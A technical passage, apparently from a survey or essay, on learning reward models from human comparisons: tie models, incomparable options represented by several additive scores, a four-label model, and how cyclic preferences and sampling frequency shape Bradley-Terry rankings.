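Developers of language models often discard even more. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of Llama 3 trained on pairs in which one answer was "better" or "significantly better" and dropped pairs of similar answers. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes a system that compared 3,600 pairs by a fixed list of criteria and kept only 1,220 after removing ties.

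Judgements of close pairs can be unreliable, which is a good reason to drop them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat their judgements after three days, and they preferred the same answer both times in only 68% of 75 comparisons. "Slightly better" judgements were less consistent than "much better" ones, so the paper tested models only on the latter. But this filtering can also remove the pairs that show how raters weigh accuracy against kindness.

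### Models that allow ties

A model can predict ties instead of splitting or discarding them. Chen and colleagues describe two extensions of the Bradley-Terry model that do this. Let g be the score gap, s(A) − s(B).

P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper started from the idea that a judge can't perceive very small differences. In their 1967 model, the judge perceives g plus some random error, and states a preference only if the perceived gap is larger than a threshold t. This gives

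P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(g − t)),

P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(−g − t)),

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. If t is 0, there are no ties and this is the Bradley-Terry model.

Roger Davidson's model, from 1970, makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two choice probabilities:

P(A over B) = e^(g/2) / (e^(g/2) + e^(−g/2) + 2ν),

P(tie) = 2ν / (e^(g/2) + e^(−g/2) + 2ν).

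A larger ν makes ties more common. Unlike Rao and Kupper's model, Davidson's keeps the Bradley-Terry odds between A and B when there is no tie. The table compares the models with t = 1.1 and ν = 1, so that equally good options tie half the time.

| Score gap | Model | A over B | Tie | B over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | Rao-Kupper | 48% | 42% | 11% |
| 1 | Davidson | 39% | 47% | 14% |
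| 3 | Rao-Kupper | 87% | 11% | 2% |
| 3 | Davidson | 67% | 30% | 3% |

In both models, a tie is most likely when the scores are equal and becomes less likely as the gap grows. Training on a tie label therefore pulls the scores together, as training on a 50/50 label does. This may not suit incomparable options, which tended to be relatively far apart in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment.

Votes in Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two chatbots' answers, seem to fit the tie models better. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that voters declared more ties between closely matched chatbots, with a median tie rate of 21.1% among pairs that split the remaining votes almost evenly. However, we would also expect an almost even split if voters often found the answers incomparable and picked one anyway.

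Adding a fourth response for incomparable options doesn't solve the problem if each option still has only one score. Drago and colleagues developed a model with separate probabilities for "equally good" and "incomparable". In its single-score version, the terms for these two responses are constants, so the ratio between their probabilities is the same for every pair. If the model predicts that raters will choose "incomparable" half as often as "equally good" for two almost identical answers, it must predict the same ratio for the curt answer and the kind one. It can therefore learn how often raters use each response, but not which pairs they find incomparable.

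### Two patterns that no threshold can fit

A threshold solves the problem of a single small improvement. Suppose a rater prefers the higher-scoring option when two scores differ by more than t, and otherwise states no preference. With t = 1, we can score X at 0, Y at 0.75 and X+ at 1.5. The rater then prefers X+ to X, because their scores differ by 1.5, but has no preference between Y and either of them, because Y is within 0.75 of both.

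The rule fails if we improve the curt answer twice and the rater still can't compare any version with the kind one. Let A be the best version, B the middle one, C the original and D the kind answer. She prefers A to B and B to C, so

s(A) > s(B) + t and s(B) > s(C) + t.

Together, these imply that s(A) > s(C) + 2t. But she doesn't prefer A to D or D to C, so

s(A) ≤ s(D) + t and s(D) ≤ s(C) + t.

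These imply that s(A) ≤ s(C) + 2t, which contradicts the earlier result.

The rule also fails if we improve each answer once. Let A be the improved curt answer and B the original, and let C be the improved kind answer and D the original. The rater prefers A to B and C to D, but can't compare A with D or C with B. Her two preferences require

s(A) > s(B) + t and s(C) > s(D) + t,

so s(A) + s(C) must be greater than s(B) + s(D) + 2t. Because she doesn't prefer A to D or C to B, we also need

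s(A) ≤ s(D) + t and s(C) ≤ s(B) + t,

so s(A) + s(C) can't be greater than s(B) + s(D) + 2t.

Simple preferences can easily produce both patterns. The flat-hunter prefers one flat to another only if it is no worse on either rent or commute, so three distant flats at different low rents and one expensive flat close to work would produce the first pattern. Better features can't make a single score fit these patterns, because the proofs apply even if each option's score can be set independently.

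Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved in 1958 that if strict preferences over a finite set are transitive and contain neither pattern, some set of scores and a fixed threshold reproduce them exactly.

Giving each option its own threshold solves only part of the problem. If the rater prefers A to B when s(A) > s(B) + t(B), a large threshold for the kind answer can make it incomparable with all three versions of the curt one. But when each answer has one improved version, adding the inequalities gives the same contradiction as before, with t(B) + t(D) in place of 2t.

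The tie models have the same limits when they predict probabilities. In Rao and Kupper's model, a rater chooses A over B more than half the time exactly when A's score exceeds B's by more than t. Davidson's model also has a fixed threshold for this, about 1.76 when ν is 1. Suppose a rater chooses A over B 95% of the time and B over C 95% of the time. To match this, Rao and Kupper's model needs a gap of t + 2.94 for each pair, so A must score 2t + 5.88 more than C. Whatever score D has, the model then predicts either at least a 95% chance of choosing A over D or at least a 95% chance of choosing D over C, though the rater can't compare D with A or C.

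### Training with tie and graded labels

Graded labels record how much better one answer is than another. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou et al., 2026) trains reward models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which have seven levels of preference, from −3 to 3. The model uses six thresholds to divide the difference between two answers' scores into seven bands, one for each level, and learns the thresholds together with the scores. Earlier methods used rules of thumb, such as giving strong preferences more weight in the loss.

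The learned thresholds were better at predicting the strength of a preference. On 448 HelpSteer2 comparisons held back from training, the model predicted the exact level 30% of the time and came within one level 73% of the time. Models trained with the earlier methods and given thresholds afterwards reached at most 16% and 49%. The learned thresholds improved predictions of which answer is better less consistently. The version with symmetric thresholds beat all three earlier methods in seven of 12 combinations of language model, dataset and benchmark.

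However, the labels don't separate ties from incomparability. In Afsharrad and colleagues' formulation, the middle level means that the rater finds the answers about equal or is unsure which is better. The model treats both cases as a score gap close to zero.

Chen and colleagues tested ties with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO calculates an answer's reward from how much training has raised its probability. Adding nearly tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better answer as the winner, made translations and summaries worse. Labelling the pairs as ties and replacing the Bradley-Terry formula with Rao and Kupper's or Davidson's avoided this. But no rater had called these pairs ties. The researchers chose the two translations with the closest scores on an automatic measure of quality, and the two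 summaries with the closest rewards from an earlier model. The results therefore support using tie models for answers of similar quality, but don't show that these models work for answers that raters cannot compare.

Other recent projects use labels that are just as ambiguous. Raters for *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model from the company Cohere, could choose only "tie" if they preferred neither answer, and the evaluation counted each tie as half a win. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) offered both "tie" and "both bad / cannot judge", but the second label covers both pairs of wrong answers, which may be equally bad, and items that raters can't judge reliably.

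Bianconi (2025), in *Multi-Dimensional Reward Learning from Preference Feedback*, tested a tie model on incomparable pairs by replacing its "tie" response with "incomparable". Simulated raters with two separate goals labelled 5,000 comparisons. The tie model's average error was 0.08 for one kind of simulated rater and 0.13 for another, where 0 means that the predicted and true probabilities are identical. Two models that kept separate scores for the two goals had errors below 0.01 for both kinds of rater. Some of the difference may arise because the modified tie model could no longer predict ties, which the simulated raters also reported. None of these experiments trained a reward model on human comparisons with separate labels for equally good and incomparable answers.

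## Can several additive scores represent incomparable options?

A single score cannot represent incomparable options. Several scores per option can, because one option may score higher than another on one measure and lower on a second. But if each score must also be a sum over steps or attributes, some incomplete preferences that several scores could otherwise represent no longer fit.

### Preferring what is better on every score

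Suppose each option has m scores, and X counts as at least as good as Y exactly when none of X's scores is lower than the matching score of Y. This rule allows every response a rater might give:

- X is better than Y if none of its scores is lower and at least one is higher.
- X and Y are equally good if all their scores match.
- X and Y are incomparable if X is higher on one score and lower on another.

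In the burn example, suppose the curt answer X scores 8 for accuracy and 2 for kindness, its improved version X+ scores 9 and 2, and the kind answer Y scores 5 and 6. X+ is better than X, and Y is incomparable with both. We could keep improving X's accuracy, and each version would beat the previous one but remain incomparable with Y. Two scores can therefore fit patterns that no single score with a threshold can.

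Economists call this a multi-utility representation. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) traces it to Efe Ok (2002) and to Evren and Ok (2011), who extended Gérard Debreu's 1954 result about complete rankings to partial preorders.

For a finite set of options, we can prove this by creating one score for each option Z, equal to 1 for options that are at least as good as Z and 0 for the rest. If X is at least as good as Y, then by transitivity X gets a 1 on every score where Y does, so none of X's scores is lower than Y's. If X is not at least as good as Y, X gets a 0 on the score for Y, and Y gets a 1.

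This construction works only for transitive preferences. If X is no lower than Y on every score, and Y is no lower than Z, then X is no lower than Z, so no number of scores can represent a cycle under this rule.

### The smallest number of scores

The construction uses as many scores as there are options, which is usually far more than necessary. Drago, Mussi and Metelli prove that the smallest possible number is the order dimension, which is the smallest number of complete rankings such that the rater prefers one option to another exactly when every ranking places it higher. Any such ranking becomes a score if we number the options from worst to best. Conversely, any score gives a ranking once we break its ties in a way that respects the rater's preferences.

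Two rankings, one by accuracy and one by kindness, are enough for the answers about the burn. Other preferences need three. Suppose a rater looks for accuracy, kindness and brevity, and prefers an answer only if it has every quality the other has and at least one more. Of six answers, three have a different single quality each, and three have a different pair of qualities each. The answer that is only accurate is worse than the two that combine accuracy with another quality, but incomparable with the one that is kind and brief.

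Some ranking must therefore put the accurate answer above the kind and brief one. That ranking also has to respect the rater's preferences, so its order includes

accurate and brief > accurate > kind and brief > kind.

The merely kind answer then ranks below the accurate and brief one. The two are incomparable, so another ranking has to reverse their order. The same is true of the merely brief answer and the accurate and kind one. Each ranking can place only one of the three single-quality answers above the answer with the other two qualities, so the order dimension is 3.

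Finding the smallest number of scores is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows polynomially with the number of options. Even deciding whether three rankings are enough is NP-hard. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can guarantee an approximation of the smallest number within a factor much smaller than the number of options.

Drago and colleagues therefore propose a fast method that may use more scores than necessary. It draws a graph with a point for each trajectory and arrows from worse trajectories to better ones, then finds the smallest number of paths that together visit every point. It turns each path into a complete ranking that places every trajectory on the path above all those it is incomparable with. If two incomparable trajectories are on different paths, one ranking places the first above the second and another does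 the reverse, as the representation requires.

Suppose again that A and B are the improved and original curt answers, C and D are the improved and original kind ones, and the rater can rank only A over B and C over D. The two paths run from B to A and from D to C. They give the rankings A, B, C, D and C, D, A, B, which agree only on the two preferences the rater has. If we number each ranking from 4 down to 1, A, B, C and D get the scores (4, 2), (3, 1), (2, 4) and (1, 3).

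The number of paths equals the width of the preferences, which is the size of the largest set in which every pair is incomparable. The width can be much larger than the order dimension. For example, if each of ten flats is cheaper but further out than the next, the flat-hunter finds every pair incomparable. Two scores, one for rent and one for commute, can represent her preferences, but the method returns ten scores because no path can include two of the flats.

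### When the scores also have to be sums

So far, each score could be any number attached to a whole option. With additive scores, option x gets

w₁·φ(x), w₂·φ(x), …, wₘ·φ(x),

where each w is a separate list of weights. We can find out whether such weights exist by extending the difference-vector test for a single score.

Let d₁, …, dₙ be the difference vectors (better minus worse) of the rater's strict preferences. The cone K consists of every vector we can build from them with non-negative multipliers:

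p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + pₙdₙ.

If the rater calls two options equally good, we add their difference vector to the list in both directions. Some finite number of additive scores then fits all her answers if and only if K contains neither of the following:

- the difference vector of an incomparable pair, in either direction
- the reverse, −d, of the difference vector d of a strict preference.

Both conditions are necessary. Suppose some set of scores fits the preferences. No score is lower for a preferred option, so w·d is at least 0 for every vector d used to build K, and therefore for every vector in K. If K contained the difference vector of an incomparable pair, one of the two options would be at least as good on every score, so they would be comparable. If K contained −d for a strict preference d, no score could be higher for the preferred option.

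The conditions are also sufficient because of Farkas' lemma, a relative of Gordan's theorem. For any vector v outside K, it guarantees weights w that make w·v negative but keep w·d at least 0 for every vector d used to build K. We find one such w for each direction of each incomparable pair, so that each option scores higher than the other under at least one score. We also find one for the reverse of each strict preference, and add these together to get a single score that is higher for the preferred option in every strict preference. This gives at most two scores per incomparable pair, plus one. A linear program can check whether a vector lies in K, so we can easily decide whether additive scores exist, even if we can't easily find the smallest number of them.

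Suppose a diner prefers steak to fish with red wine, but can't compare them with white wine. As before, A1 is steak, A2 fish, B1 red wine and B2 white wine. She prefers A1B1 to A2B1, and A1B2 and A2B2 are incomparable. With one feature for each dish and each wine, both pairs have the same difference vector:

φ(A1B1) − φ(A2B1) = φ(A1B2) − φ(A2B2) = (1, −1, 0, 0).

The incomparable difference is therefore in K, and no number of additive scores can fit her answers. In each additive score, the gap between steak and fish is the same with either wine, so if every score rates steak above fish with red wine, none can rate fish above steak with white.

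Two scores can fit these preferences if they don't have to be additive, for example (2, 2) for A1B1, (1, 1) for A2B1, (2, 1) for A1B2 and (1, 2) for A2B2. Two additive scores can also fit them if we add the feature for a good match between wine and dish. One score is then 1 for steak and 0 for fish, and the other is 1 for a good match and 0 for a bad one. Steak with red wine beats fish with red wine on both scores, while each of the two meals with white wine beats the other on one score.

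With several additive scores, whether two options are comparable depends only on the direction of their difference, not its size, because K contains every positive multiple of its vectors. Suppose a rater prefers a clip with four more steps of walking and two more on the floor, but can't decide when it has two more steps of walking and one more on the floor. Additive scores can't represent this, because the second difference is half the first. They also can't represent someone who accepts a small trade-off but hesitates over a larger one in the same proportions.

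Preferences that involve a trade-off determine the weights more precisely. Suppose a rater prefers more kindness at the same accuracy, and also accepts one point less kindness for three points more accuracy. With accuracy listed first, the difference vectors are (0, 1) and (3, −1). They form a wedge whose two edges give two scores, accuracy alone and accuracy plus three times kindness. The answers X and Y differ by (3, −4), which is 3 on the first score and −9 on the second, so they remain incomparable. With two features, two additive scores are always enough if any number is. With three or more features, the wedge becomes a cone that can have any number of faces, and the preferences may need a score for each.

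### Approximating the scores with rewards

If no additive scores fit, we can look for the closest ones. Additive scores are useful because an agent can plan efficiently with rewards for single steps, while planning with an arbitrary score for each whole trajectory is generally intractable. Drago, Mussi and Metelli therefore choose the trajectory scores and the rewards together, so that the two are as close as possible.

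Consider a single complete ranking of n trajectories. The vector u contains a score for each trajectory, and r contains a reward for each combination of time step, state and action. The matrix B has a row for each trajectory, with a 1 for every combination that occurs in it and a 0 elsewhere, so Br is the list of returns. The program finds the u and r that minimize

‖u − Br‖²,

the sum of the squared differences between scores and returns. The best trajectory must have a score of 1 and the worst a score of 0, and each trajectory must score at least ε more than the next one down. Engineers choose the gap ε in advance.

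For any given u, finding the best r is an ordinary least-squares problem. The solution is

r = (BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀu,

and substituting it leaves a quadratic program in u alone, which standard software can solve efficiently. The paper claims that the inverse exists when B includes every possible sequence of states and actions, but this is wrong if there are two or more time steps. Every trajectory has exactly one state and action at each step, so the columns for each step add up to the same column of ones, and BᵀB has no inverse. The mistake is harmless, because any least-squares solution gives the same returns.

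With m rankings, the program does this for all of them at once and adds up the squared errors. The minimum total, η*, measures how far the best-fitting returns are from the scores.

We can work out η* by hand for the diner who ranks steak with red wine first, then fish with white, steak with white, and fish with red. The two steps are the dish and the wine. In any sum of rewards, the returns of her two favourite meals have the same total as those of the other two. Her scores can't satisfy this because the best meal beats the worst by 1 and the second beats the third by at least ε, so the totals differ by at least 1 + ε. The smallest squared error is (1 + ε)²/4, which is about 0.30 if ε is 0.1.

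More than one solution has this error, and they can recommend different meals:

| Meal | Scores, solution 1 | Returns, solution 1 | Scores, solution 2 | Returns, solution 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steak, red | 1.0 | 0.725 | 1.0 | 0.725 |
| Fish, white | 0.9 | 0.625 | 0.2 | −0.075 |
| Steak, white | 0.8 | 1.075 | 0.1 | 0.375 |
| Fish, red | 0.0 | 0.275 | 0.0 | 0.275 |

In solution 1, an agent that maximizes the return picks steak with white wine, which the diner ranks third, but in solution 2 it picks her favourite.

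### What the error bound guarantees

Drago and colleagues also prove a bound on how much an agent can lose by using the returns Br instead of the scores u. The agent follows a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and we judge the policy by its average scores over the trajectories it may produce. A policy is undominated if no other does at least as well on every score and better on at least one. The theorem compares the undominated policies under u with those under Br. For each policy in one group, the other group contains a policy that falls short of it by at most

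2√(mη*),

where the shortfall is the total over all scores on which it does worse.

The factor of 2 arises because the agent can both undervalue a good policy and overvalue a worse one. If no trajectory's return differs from its score by more than e, each of these errors is at most e, so the agent loses at most 2e. Since η* is the sum of all squared errors, the largest error is at most √η*. With m scores, the largest errors in each score add up to at most √(mη*).

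This guarantee can be very weak. For the diner, the bound is 2√0.3025 = 1.1, but the loss can't exceed 1 because all her scores lie between 0 and 1. The actual loss in solution 1 is 0.2. The bound also loosens as the number of trajectories grows, because η* sums their squared errors. If 10,000 trajectories each have an error of 0.01, η* is 1 and the bound for a single score is 2, although the argument above shows that the loss is at most 0.02.

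η* also depends on the gap ε. Suppose an option can have any combination of three features, worth 4, 3 and 2 points. The eight possible totals are 9, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 0, so a sum reproduces the ranking perfectly. If we rescale the totals to run from 0 to 1, the smallest gap between them is 1/9, or about 0.11, and no other additive scores with this ranking have a larger one. If an engineer sets ε to 0.12, η* is above zero even though the ranking is additive. If ε is very small, however, the program can give conflicting trajectories almost the same score, so the error may be tiny even if the returns reverse their order.

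With incomparable options, η* also depends on which rankings the engineer uses. Suppose a diner can't compare any of the four meals. The ranking in the table and its reverse represent this correctly, but neither is additive, so η* is above zero. The engineer could instead use another ranking and its reverse: steak with red, steak with white, fish with red, then fish with white. Both are additive, so η* is zero for a suitable gap. The paper treats a positive η* as a sign that no step-by-step rewards can represent the preferences, but this is true only for the chosen rankings and gap. The cone test doesn't depend on which rankings or gap the engineer chooses.

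The program also requires the rater's full set of preferences, and even a short task with ten states, two actions and four time steps can have 160,000 trajectories. The paper reports no experiments and leaves learning from a limited sample of comparisons to later work.

### Learning from four labels

Drago and colleagues (2026) learn the scores from comparisons that a rater labels as better, worse, equally good or incomparable. Each score is a weighted sum of features, and the engineer chooses the number of scores in advance. The model assumes that raters answer "incomparable" because the options conflict on something they value. If a rater gives this answer because a clip is confusing, the model will learn a conflict that doesn't exist.

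Drago and colleagues require the most likely label to depend on the differences between the two options' scores. It must be "better" when all the differences are large and positive, "worse" when they are all large and negative, "equally good" when they are all close to zero, and "incomparable" when they are large but have conflicting signs.

No model with two or more scores can meet these requirements and have a log loss that is convex in δ for every label. A convex loss never curves downwards, so if no small change lowers it, no larger change will either. Without convexity, training can stop at a local minimum that isn't the best solution.

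The proof follows the line δ = (x, −x) for two scores, as x goes from very negative to very positive. "Incomparable" must be the most likely of the four labels at both ends, so its probability there is above 25% and its loss levels off at a finite value. Because the loss is convex and levels off at both ends, it must be constant, so "incomparable" has the same probability q along the whole line. In the middle, "equally good" must be more likely than "incomparable", so q is below 50%.

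The probability of "equally good" must fall to zero at both ends of the line. Otherwise its loss would level off at one end too, and convexity would prevent the loss from rising towards that end. "Equally good" would then be at least as likely there as in the middle, so its probability would be above q, but "incomparable" must be the most likely label at the ends. "Better" and "worse" must therefore share the remaining probability, 1 − q, at both ends. Each has a probability below q and therefore above 1 − 2q, which is positive. Their losses also level off at both ends, so by convexity their probabilities are constant along the line. This leaves no probability for "equally good" anywhere on the line, although it must be the most likely label in the middle.

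Drago and colleagues therefore accept a loss that isn't convex. Their model gives each label a value h, called a logit:

h(better) = (δ₁ + … + δₘ)/2

h(worse) = −(δ₁ + … + δₘ)/2

h(equally good) = α

h(incomparable) = γ√m × std(δ) + β

The probability of each label is e^h divided by the sum of e^h over all four labels. std(δ) is the standard deviation of the differences, which is zero if the first option leads by the same amount on every score. The constants α and β describe how readily the rater uses the last two labels, and γ is her sensitivity to conflict. With one score and no "incomparable" label, this is Davidson's tie model.

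For two scores with α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, the model predicts:

| Differences in the two scores | Better | Worse | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| 4 and 4 | 94% | 0% | 5% | 2% |
| 4 and 0 | 51% | 1% | 19% | 29% |
| 4 and −4 | 5% | 5% | 13% | 78% |

The model is less strict than the rule that an option must be at least as good on every score to count as better. Under that rule, two options are incomparable if one leads by 10 on one score and trails by 0.01 on the other, whereas the model gives "better" an 80% chance. But the model also gives "incomparable" a 29% chance when the differences are 4 and 0, even though the scores don't conflict, because the standard deviation measures how much the differences vary, even if none is negative.

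A suitable γ can keep "better" more likely than "incomparable" whenever one option is at least as good on every score and better on one. With two scores, γ must be below about 0.71. With three, it must be between about 0.31 and 0.61 to meet the other requirements as well, and with four or more, no value works.

### What the labels reveal about each score

The predictions depend only on the sum of the score differences and how widely they vary. Even with unlimited data from a rater who follows the model, we can't distinguish sets of scores that agree on both. If γ is known and the comparisons are varied enough, we can identify two scores, but not which is which. With three or more scores, infinitely many sets fit equally well, because we can rotate the scores without changing their sum or spread. A learned score may then mix accuracy with kindness and brevity, so an engineer can't safely treat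 it as a measure of one quality.

The sum of the scores is always identifiable, so an agent that gives every score equal weight learns the right behaviour. With two scores, any policy that is best for some weighting of the learned scores is also best for some weighting of the true ones, provided the engineer hasn't set γ below its true value. With three scores, Drago and colleagues' guarantee of an undominated policy holds only if the weights are close enough to equal. It covers weights of 60%, 20% and 20%, but not 80%, 10% and 10%.

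More comparisons also don't remove local minima. The paper's bound on prediction error has one part that shrinks as the dataset grows and another proportional to how often the rater answers "incomparable". For two scores, the researchers give a method that finds the best solution by solving a finite number of convex problems, but they leave the case of three scores open.

The problem may be smaller in practice than in theory. Bianconi tested two earlier models of this kind on all 44,850 pairs among 300 simulated trajectories. The final losses from ten training runs of each model differed by less than 1%, so the runs probably found equally good solutions.

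Neither work used human labels in its experiments. In the 2026 paper, a program labelled 5,000 pairs of 20-step walks on a five-by-five grid. The two goals were to reach a target in the bottom-right corner and to stay near the top row. The learned rewards, averaged over ten runs, closely matched the true rewards for both goals, apart from a constant shift in each. When the researchers added a third goal, avoiding cells next to obstacles, part of the penalty for obstacles appeared in the other two scores. The score for the top row also gave a positive reward for reaching the target, as expected from the theory of rotated scores.

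This was a favourable test, because the researchers fitted the same model that the simulated rater followed, with γ set to its true value. It shows that the method can recover two scores when its assumptions hold, but not that people use "incomparable" the way the model assumes.

### Choosing among undominated policies

Several scores leave the agent with a set of undominated policies, and someone still has to choose one. Even finding the set is difficult if we know only how the rater ranks trajectories. Drago, Mussi and Metelli say that one policy dominates another only if it is better on average for every set of scores that fits the preferences. This is easy to check for a complete ranking, because the dominating policy must be at least as likely to produce the top trajectory, at least as likely to produce one of the top two, and so on.

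In their example, one policy produces the four trajectories, from best to worst, with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 10% and 20%. Another produces them with probabilities of 30%, 20%, 40% and 10%. The first is more likely to produce one of the top two (70% to 50%) but less likely to produce one of the top three (80% to 90%), so neither dominates. If the trajectories score 4, 3, 2 and 1, the first policy has the higher expected score (2.9 to 2.7). If they score 10, 9, 8 and 1, the second does (8.1 to 7.7). Policies can therefore be incomparable even when the rater can rank every trajectory.

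If some trajectories are incomparable, the same condition must hold for every complete ranking consistent with the preferences. Ten mutually incomparable trajectories have more than 3.6 million such rankings. The condition can still be checked in polynomial time, although Drago and colleagues found no polynomial-time method and conjecture that the problem is hard. The top part of any consistent ranking is a set that includes, for each trajectory in it, everything the rater prefers to that trajectory. We therefore only need to check that no set of this kind is less likely under the first policy than under the second. This is a maximum-closure problem, which standard network-flow algorithms solve in time polynomial in the number of trajectories. The harder obstacle is that the number of trajectories grows exponentially with the length of the task.

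Using more scores also makes it rarer for one option to beat another. If the scores were independent and never tied, one option would be better on every score in 50% of random pairs with two scores, 6% with five and 0.2% with ten. A long list of scores may describe a rater's values more fully but rank so few pairs that the agent has very little basis for choosing.

The usual solution is to give each score a weight and add them up. If the scores are additive, the result is

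(λ₁w₁ + … + λₘwₘ)·φ(x),

where λ₁, …, λₘ are the weights on the scores. This is an ordinary additive reward model, so it ranks the curt answer against the kind one after all. The advantage over fitting a single score from the start is that an engineer or user can see the conflict and choose the weights deliberately.

The comparisons don't determine these weights, because an "incomparable" label shows only that each option is better on some score. Drago and colleagues describe an alternative in which raters see a set of weights with each pair and say which trajectory is better under those weights. This provides the missing information, but raters then have to judge how much better one trajectory is than the other for each goal, which is harder than comparing the trajectories as a whole.

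Weighted sums can also exclude compromises. Suppose three answers score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). All three are undominated, but no weights make (4, 4) the best. With equal weights, it scores 4 and the others score 5, and unequal weights favour one of the extremes even more. Tossing a coin between the extremes gives an average of (5, 5), so an agent that cares only about averages has no reason to choose the compromise, though someone who will receive only one answer may still prefer it.

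Without fixed weights, an agent can end up with an answer the rater likes less than the one it started with. Suppose the agent may replace its current answer with any other that isn't worse. It can replace X+ with Y, because the two are incomparable, and then Y with X for the same reason, even though the rater prefers X+ to X. Any fixed positive weights prevent this, because they always rank X+ above X.

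## What does a reward model learn from preferences that form a cycle?

Giving each option several scores can represent incomplete preferences, but no number of scores can represent a cycle. A model that gives each option one score can still be trained on cyclic comparisons, and engineers can use its scores as a reward. The highest-scoring option then depends partly on how often raters compared each pair.

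### Why no scores fit a cycle

For any three options, the score differences around the loop add up to zero:

(s(A) − s(B)) + (s(B) − s(C)) + (s(C) − s(A)) = 0.

If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a reward model that fits all three preferences must make the score differences A − B, B − C and C − A positive. But these differences add up to zero, because each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they can't all be positive. The same is true of a cycle of any length. The proof only requires each option to have a single score, so it applies to a neural network with billions of parameters as well as to a sum of four attribute scores.

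Adding features to a reward model can expose a cycle. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example with three answers and two yes-or-no features. The features are (1, 0) for answer A, (0, 1) for B and (1, 1) for C. Two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A model that uses only the first feature must give A and C the same score, so it can't represent the preference for C over A. There is no cycle in this model because it treats A and C as the same answer, so the preferences for A over B and B over C cancel out. A model that uses both features can give each answer its own score, but no three scores fit all three preferences.

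The Bradley-Terry model has to match probabilities as well as the order of the options. Let ℓ(A, B) be the log-odds of choosing A over B, which the model sets equal to s(A) − s(B). The log-odds around every triangle must then add up to zero:

ℓ(A, B) + ℓ(B, C) + ℓ(C, A) = 0.

Conversely, if every triangle meets this condition, we can pick any option R as a reference and give each option X the score ℓ(X, R). Then

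s(X) − s(Y) = ℓ(X, R) + ℓ(R, Y) = ℓ(X, Y),

so the scores reproduce every probability.

Transitive preferences can fail this test too. If a rater chooses A over B, B over C and A over C 90% of the time each, the log-odds around the triangle add up to 2.2 instead of zero. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best fit predicts 84% for A over B and for B over C, and 96% for A over C. These probabilities are wrong, but the model still ranks the three options correctly, whereas with a cycle it can't match all three preferences.

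### Three consistent raters in a circle

Suppose three raters rank three answers as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two-thirds of the raters then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Each preference has log-odds of ln 2, so the log-odds around the cycle add up to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08.

If the raters judge all three pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry log loss is lowest when the answers have equal scores. Every answer has the same position in the cycle, so for any set of scores, moving each score to the next answer doesn't change the loss, and neither does moving it again. This gives three sets of scores with the same loss. Because the loss is convex, the average of the three sets can't have a higher loss than they do, and in that average every answer has the same score.

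The table compares equal scores with a strict ranking and with a model that stores a separate probability for each pair.

| Model | Log loss | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 0.693 | 1/2, by guessing |
| Scores of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 for A, B and C | 0.754 | 5/9 |
| A probability of 2/3 for each majority preference | 0.637 | 2/3 |

Equal scores give a log loss about 0.057 nats per comparison above the attainable minimum (a nat is the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural). The rankings ABC, BCA and CAB each predict 5/9 of choices correctly, which is better than guessing, while the three reverse rankings predict 4/9. ABC still has a higher log loss than equal scores because its most confident prediction, that A is preferred to C, is usually wrong. If random variation in training leaves tiny differences between the scores, the model's accuracy could therefore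 be 56% or 44%.

The excess loss is small because the majorities are small. If every rater has a consistent ranking, a cycle of three options with equal majorities can't have majorities above two thirds, since each rater can agree with at most two of the cycle's three preferences. A single person who followed the cycle 90% of the time on each pair would cause a much larger excess loss, about 0.37, but the best-fitting scores for the three options would still be equal.

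### Comparing one pair more often

If the same raters judge A against B twice as often as each of the other pairs, the best-fitting scores are about 0.13 for A, 0 for C and −0.13 for B.

| Choice | Raters | Model, equal sampling | Model, A and B compared twice as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 67% | 50% | 57% |
| B over C | 67% | 50% | 47% |
| C over A | 67% | 50% | 47% |

The extra comparisons raise A's score and lower B's, so the model ranks the answers A, C, B and gets two of the three majority preferences backwards. This ranking predicts only half the choices in the training data correctly, while A, B, C would predict 58%. With the same opinions, B would have come first if the raters had compared B and C twice as often instead, and C would have come first if they had compared C and A twice as often.

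Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that this is a general problem. If a language model generates the training pairs and the Bradley-Terry model can't fit the raters' preferences exactly, the learned score differences depend on how often the language model produces each answer.

When preferences form a cycle, the reward model's ranking could keep changing if engineers collect new comparisons during training, as Christiano and colleagues did. Suppose people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and a language model gives A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. C gets the highest score (0.17, against 0 for A and −0.17 for B) because it beats A, the most common answer. Reinforcement learning then makes C more common. Once C is the most common answer, a newly fitted reward model gives the highest score to B, and a later one to A.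 This could continue even if nobody changed their mind. Dong and colleagues prove that a similar training loop can settle only when every answer the language model still gives has the same reward.

Small changes in who the raters are can have the same effect. Munos and colleagues describe three groups of people. The first always prefers A to B, the second B to C, and the third C to A, and each group chooses at random within the other two pairs. B has the highest score if the groups have 32, 34 and 34 members, but A does if they have 34, 33 and 33. An agent that always picks the highest-scoring answer would switch from B to A because two raters in a hundred changed.

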